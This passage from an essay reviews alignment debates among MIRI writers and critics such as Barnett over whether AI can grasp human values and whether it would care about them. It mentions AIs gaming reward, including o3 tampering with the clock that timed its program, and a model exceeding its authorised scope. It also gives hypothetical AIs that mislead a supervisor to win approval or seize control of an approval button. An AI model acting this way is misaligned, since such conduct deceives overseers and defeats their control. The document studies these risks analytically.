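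Sotala once defended the strong claim about difficulty, but now defends a weaker one, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He bases this partly on a conversation with someone who reported having no emotional empathy. Until fairly late in life, this person thought other people cried deliberately to win sympathy, yet was socially successful and even charismatic. The person realised that crying wasn't a tactic only when a romantic partner was crying in their arms.

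This is one person's recollection, and it shows only that someone can behave acceptably for years with a badly mistaken idea of what other people are doing. A rescue machine that learned from watching crews might have a similar gap, and carry people out because that is what usually happens after an alarm. Sotala adds that many people may behave decently mainly because others hold them to account, and that an AI could likewise learn to behave decently only while it was accountable.

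### Bensinger's reply

In September 2013, Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had already answered an earlier article by Loosemore. Bensinger argued that a superintelligence could grant a wish disastrously without being too stupid to understand it, too weak to grant it properly, or malicious. He summed this up by saying that the genie knows but doesn't care. "Caring" here means only that the wisher's intention guides what the machine does, and it need not involve any feeling. A superintelligence would understand the intention, probably better than the wisher, but would use that understanding to pursue whatever goal it actually had.

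Much of Bensinger's argument is about timing. Programmers have to put the goal into an early and fairly limited system, which he calls the seed, and the seed then improves itself until it is superintelligent. Only the superintelligence could tell them exactly what to write, but it does not exist until after they have written the goal. Instructing the seed to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to understand them would not avoid the problem, because the programmers would have to code that instruction too, and their own imperfect idea of "the right values" would determine what the seed adopted. Bensinger grants that code which made an AI truly care about its programmers' intentions would work, but he thinks finding that code would mean solving the problem rather than getting around it.

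Loosemore complained that this answered a claim he had not made. He was discussing a machine that sincerely has the goal of making people happy, and whose goal code includes a check that its plans fit the description its makers gave. Running the check would be as much a goal for such a machine as anything else. A reader replied that this assumes the hard part, which is giving the machine that goal in the first place. If its real goal is something else, its behaviour is coherent and looks mad only to people who thought they had given it a different goal. In the Outcome Pump example, the explosion is consistent with a goal of distance from the building.

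Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the check itself. Yudkowsky agreed that having the machine consult its programmers was a very good idea, but he thought that a machine built to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult people before acting would rewire them without asking first.

A machine that always asked before acting would be much safer than the Outcome Pump. But it could still get approval by misleading a fire chief, for instance by describing the explosion as "venting the building". Loosemore's design therefore needs more than a rule that the machine must ask first. The machine must also have the goal of ensuring that the chief understands the plan.

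Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring has held up better than his argument about timing. Developers of language models try to shape a system's goals after it already understands a great deal about what they want, not before. They first train a network to predict an enormous amount of human text, from which it learns what people mean by "rescue", and only then train it to behave in certain ways. This order doesn't guarantee that the later training will make the network care, but it removes the obstacle Bensinger considered most important.

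### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's writers should have become more optimistic once this happened. He does not say they expected AI to misunderstand human values, and he thinks people who say so are attacking a straw man. His argument is mainly about extraction, and it goes roughly like this:

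1. MIRI's writers thought it would be hard to obtain an explicit function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is by human standards.
2. Such a function is more than understanding. A system that understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but people can consult a function.
3. The function only has to judge about as well as an ordinary person.
4. GPT-4 comes close to this standard when people ask it which outcomes are good or bad, and it answers in words they can read.
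5. This part of making AI safe is therefore easier than MIRI's writers had suggested.

In the burning-building example, if someone described an ending in which the mother is hurtling through the air, GPT-4 would answer that this was not a rescue. Barnett expected models that handle pictures and other media to make such judgements soon too. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about rescues. Even if it doesn't, its developers would have a criterion to put into a machine, and finding one was supposed to be difficult in itself.

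Barnett supports the opening premise with older MIRI material. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett also quotes an article from Arbital, a site that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on the subject. The article describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value, and suggests that having such a function would probably solve "the whole problem" of identifying values.

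The third premise is more doubtful. Barnett bases it partly on the 2007 post, where Yudkowsky refers to the judgements "you would make", which a finite brain contains. An ordinary person's judgement would certainly have been enough to reject the explosion. But it may not be enough for every plan that a powerful machine might find, and Soares disagreed with Barnett on this point.

### What MIRI's writers answered

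Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences. He compared having it in the AI's predictions to having smooth ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The bearings would help, but they are not the main problem. Barnett pointed out that he had explicitly said he was not making the claim Yudkowsky was denying.

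Predicting preferences and having them are also harder to tell apart in GPT-4 than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. A commenter noted that for such a model, predicting what people want and doing it are nearly the same thing, because it acts by predicting text, so when it predicts a helpful answer it also gives one. Another asked what evidence there was that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Nobody can yet settle this by inspecting the model, so both sides rely mainly on how models behave.

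In reply, Soares accepted that GPT-4 could say what to do if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, and didn't dispute that it was nearly as good as ordinary people at such judgements. But he denied that ordinary people can directly pick out concepts that remain worth pursuing when a superintelligence pursues them. On his view, a model could judge every fire in the training data correctly and still be useless as the goal of a machine that searches hard for the highest score.

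When Barnett asked him for a prediction, Soares described a test in which developers would train a model only on data from 1990 or earlier and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to suggest the kind of indirect goal that researchers have proposed since 1990, such as working out what people would want after careful reflection. He called the test only tangential, and a model could indeed fail it for lack of philosophical originality while still judging rescues well.

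Bensinger expected preferences to be harder to instil in an AI than knowledge. If an AI is wrong about chemistry, its predictions fail and training corrects it, so reality "bites back". He argued that a wrong preference isn't corrected in the same way. A commenter objected that developers decide what training penalises, so they can penalise a bad choice as heavily as a false belief. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi but believes the best way to do this is to make diamonds, as its programmers ask. Training scores it the same as an AI that wants diamonds.

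The example shows that an AI can behave well with the wrong goal, but not that training often produces such an AI. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has to work out the right behaviour each time, which is a step an AI whose goal is the person's safety doesn't need. The goal of winning people's approval is more worrying, because training often measures approval. While the crew is watching, an AI with this goal will carry the mother out just as carefully as one whose goal is her safety.

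### Long descriptions and short pointers

Once a machine understands human values, it isn't obvious why their complexity should still matter. Yudkowsky answers that people have no reliable way to put anything into an AI's preferences, and that an unreliable method becomes more dangerous when there is a lot to put in. One commenter, summing up Barnett's side, suggested that what has to be put in could now be a very short piece of code that queries GPT about what is good.

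A critic replied that equally short code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Others thought this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and knows little about the situation, whereas a language model inside the machine could use all the information the machine has.

If people cannot choose an AI's goal, the AI is very unlikely to get the right one by chance. Suppose a full description of a good rescue takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. The chance of producing it with 8,000 coin tosses is 1 in 2<sup>8,000</sup>. If a trained system already has a million concepts and one of them is the right one, about 20 bits are enough to pick it out, but the chance of picking it at random is still only one in a million.

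A one-in-a-million chance is still hopeless, but the odds are no better for a simple goal. If "diamond" is another of the million concepts, picking it out also takes 20 bits. Developers who leave the goal to chance will almost certainly miss, however simple it is. If they can choose a concept reliably, a complicated one is as easy to choose as a simple one. A commenter on the 2007 post similarly said that the argument from luck works without the complexity of value. Complexity would matter more if developers could settle some features of the goal but had to leave the rest to chance.

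A short pointer can also pick out a neighbouring concept instead of the intended one. "What the crew would count as a rescue if they knew everything" and "what the crew will report as a rescue" may be about equally easy to pick out. They agree in nearly every training fire and differ only when the crew is mistaken or the machine can deceive them.

### The May 2024 note

In a May 2024 note at the top of the 2007 post, Yudkowsky denied that he and MIRI had ever expected superintelligences to find human values hard to understand or predict. He said the post is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, which matters to a larger argument because it affects how much someone would have to get a superintelligence to want.

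In the comments, Barnett argued that if developers had a reliable function for judging outcomes, they would no longer have to make an AI care about something as complex as human values. The AI would only have to care about the function, which they could connect to it directly. Yudkowsky objected that the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it were a person pressing a button, for example, an AI that wanted the button pressed could drug the person or build a robot to take control of the button.

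Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, because judging a plan tends to be easier than inventing one and supervisors could use other AI tools to help. This is plausible for the explosion, which a fire chief could reject immediately. It is less plausible for a plan that gets the mother out but weakens a wall that will fall on somebody an hour later.

Yudkowsky thought Barnett was changing the subject. He said the post shows that crisp physical conditions don't express what people want, whatever later methods might achieve. Barnett did not dispute this, and it is true of the wishes in the story. Distance, an intact building and a position outside the walls are all physical conditions that can be met even if the woman is dead.

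### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter suggested that the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations. MIRI's writers meant something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought about it for much longer. GPT-4 can report what people say they value, but so can a random stranger. Working out what people would conclude after long reflection would take new concepts and moral arguments, which the commenter thought were far beyond GPT-4. He also doubted that "what people would conclude" is a coherent idea.

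Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky's most ambitious plans required extrapolated values. But he noted that Yudkowsky had advised people to build AIs for limited tasks first, and that the Arbital articles also treat specifying a limited task as difficult. Their example is curing cancer without killing the patients or causing other harm. Barnett thought GPT-4 was real progress on this smaller problem, since it can usually tell what a user means and ask about ambiguities.

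Rescuing someone from a fire is a limited task of this kind. We can know that the mother and the firemen should come out alive without extrapolating anyone's volition. The other sense matters in cases like Terri Schiavo's, where people who had thought for years still disagreed. A model could report each side's view accurately and still be unable to predict what, if anything, they would all accept after another century of argument.

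### What the older texts support

MIRI's writers published little that supports the popular claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that more intelligence would not correct the smiley-face error. In 2013 Bensinger assumed that a superintelligence would understand its makers. Soares wrote in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

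MIRI's researchers saw specifying human intentions as a serious problem, in addition to making an AI care about them. In their 2017 technical agenda, they wrote that putting the operators' full intentions into a machine-readable form was "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks." They proposed that machines learn values from data instead, just as they learn to recognise cats, so that nobody would have to specify the values by hand. They also wrote that developers would have to deliberately build the system to pursue the intentions it worked out. Both problems therefore appear in the texts, as Barnett says, but MIRI's writers are right that solving specification would not have made an AI care.

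One of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that the two of them had failed to predict that AI would command language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people in general science, and that this had changed some of their views. Years earlier, a commenter had written that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky had replied, "Well said." If the commenter had been right, people would have had little time to consult a fluent but limited model about what a goal should contain. They have now had such models for several years, which gives Barnett's argument force even if MIRI's writers never held the cruder view.

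Yudkowsky's note accurately describes the thesis of the 2007 post, but the post begins by sorting genies into safe and unsafe kinds and later mentions genies of greater intelligence, so readers had some reason to think of AI. In a review attached to Barnett's post, one reader calls it implausible to deny that the story is an AI parable.

Whatever Yudkowsky intended, the story shows very little about whether a machine would care. The Outcome Pump enforces whatever measure the user enters, and the user's difficulty is in expressing one. The story therefore illustrates Barnett's specification problem much better than the problem of getting an AI to adopt a goal, which MIRI's writers now emphasise.

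### Evidence from what models do

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the second problem in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to behave in a certain way can leave it with drives that match the training only loosely. For example, evolution gave people a taste for sweetness that once led them to energy-rich food, but they now satisfy it with sucralose, which provides almost no energy.

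Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book offers hardly any empirical evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and wrote partly to answer critics who say its work will destroy the world. It is fair to ask for better evidence, but some claims in the dispute can be tested, including Soares's prediction about the model trained on old data.

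Barnett's position has also become easier to test. A year after his original post, he restated it with more weight on the fact that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them and do not pursue a flawed goal to its literal extreme. This claim is about how models act as well as what can be extracted from them, and everyday use mostly supports it. For example, someone who asks a model for help getting an elderly parent out of a burning building gets sensible advice about calling the fire service.

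Kovarik, who also took part in the 2023 discussion, accepted that current models care about people's preferences and about the rules their developers give them. He wanted to know whether they would still do so in unfamiliar situations, under much stronger optimisation, or when they also cared about something else. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, build models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules.

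The most relevant failures are those in which a model can say what the user wanted but does something else. In METR's tests, for example, o3 tampered with the clock that timed its program. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended behaviour of this kind, it answered no every time. The model could evidently recognise that such behaviour went against the user's intention, but it was answering a direct question, so its answers don't prove that it was taking that intention into account while it worked.

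The problem has persisted in more capable models. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. This is weaker evidence of a gap between knowing and acting than o3's answers are, because the model may have misjudged the limit. The result would support Bensinger's point only if the model recognised the limit and exceeded it anyway.

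This evidence is about the model's conduct, and neither case gives any reason to think that the model was confused about who or what is a human being. A rescue machine with a similar fault might correctly identify the mother through the smoke, then go past her to disable the alarm that measured its performance. Showing it more pictures of people would not help, because it would already have recognised her.
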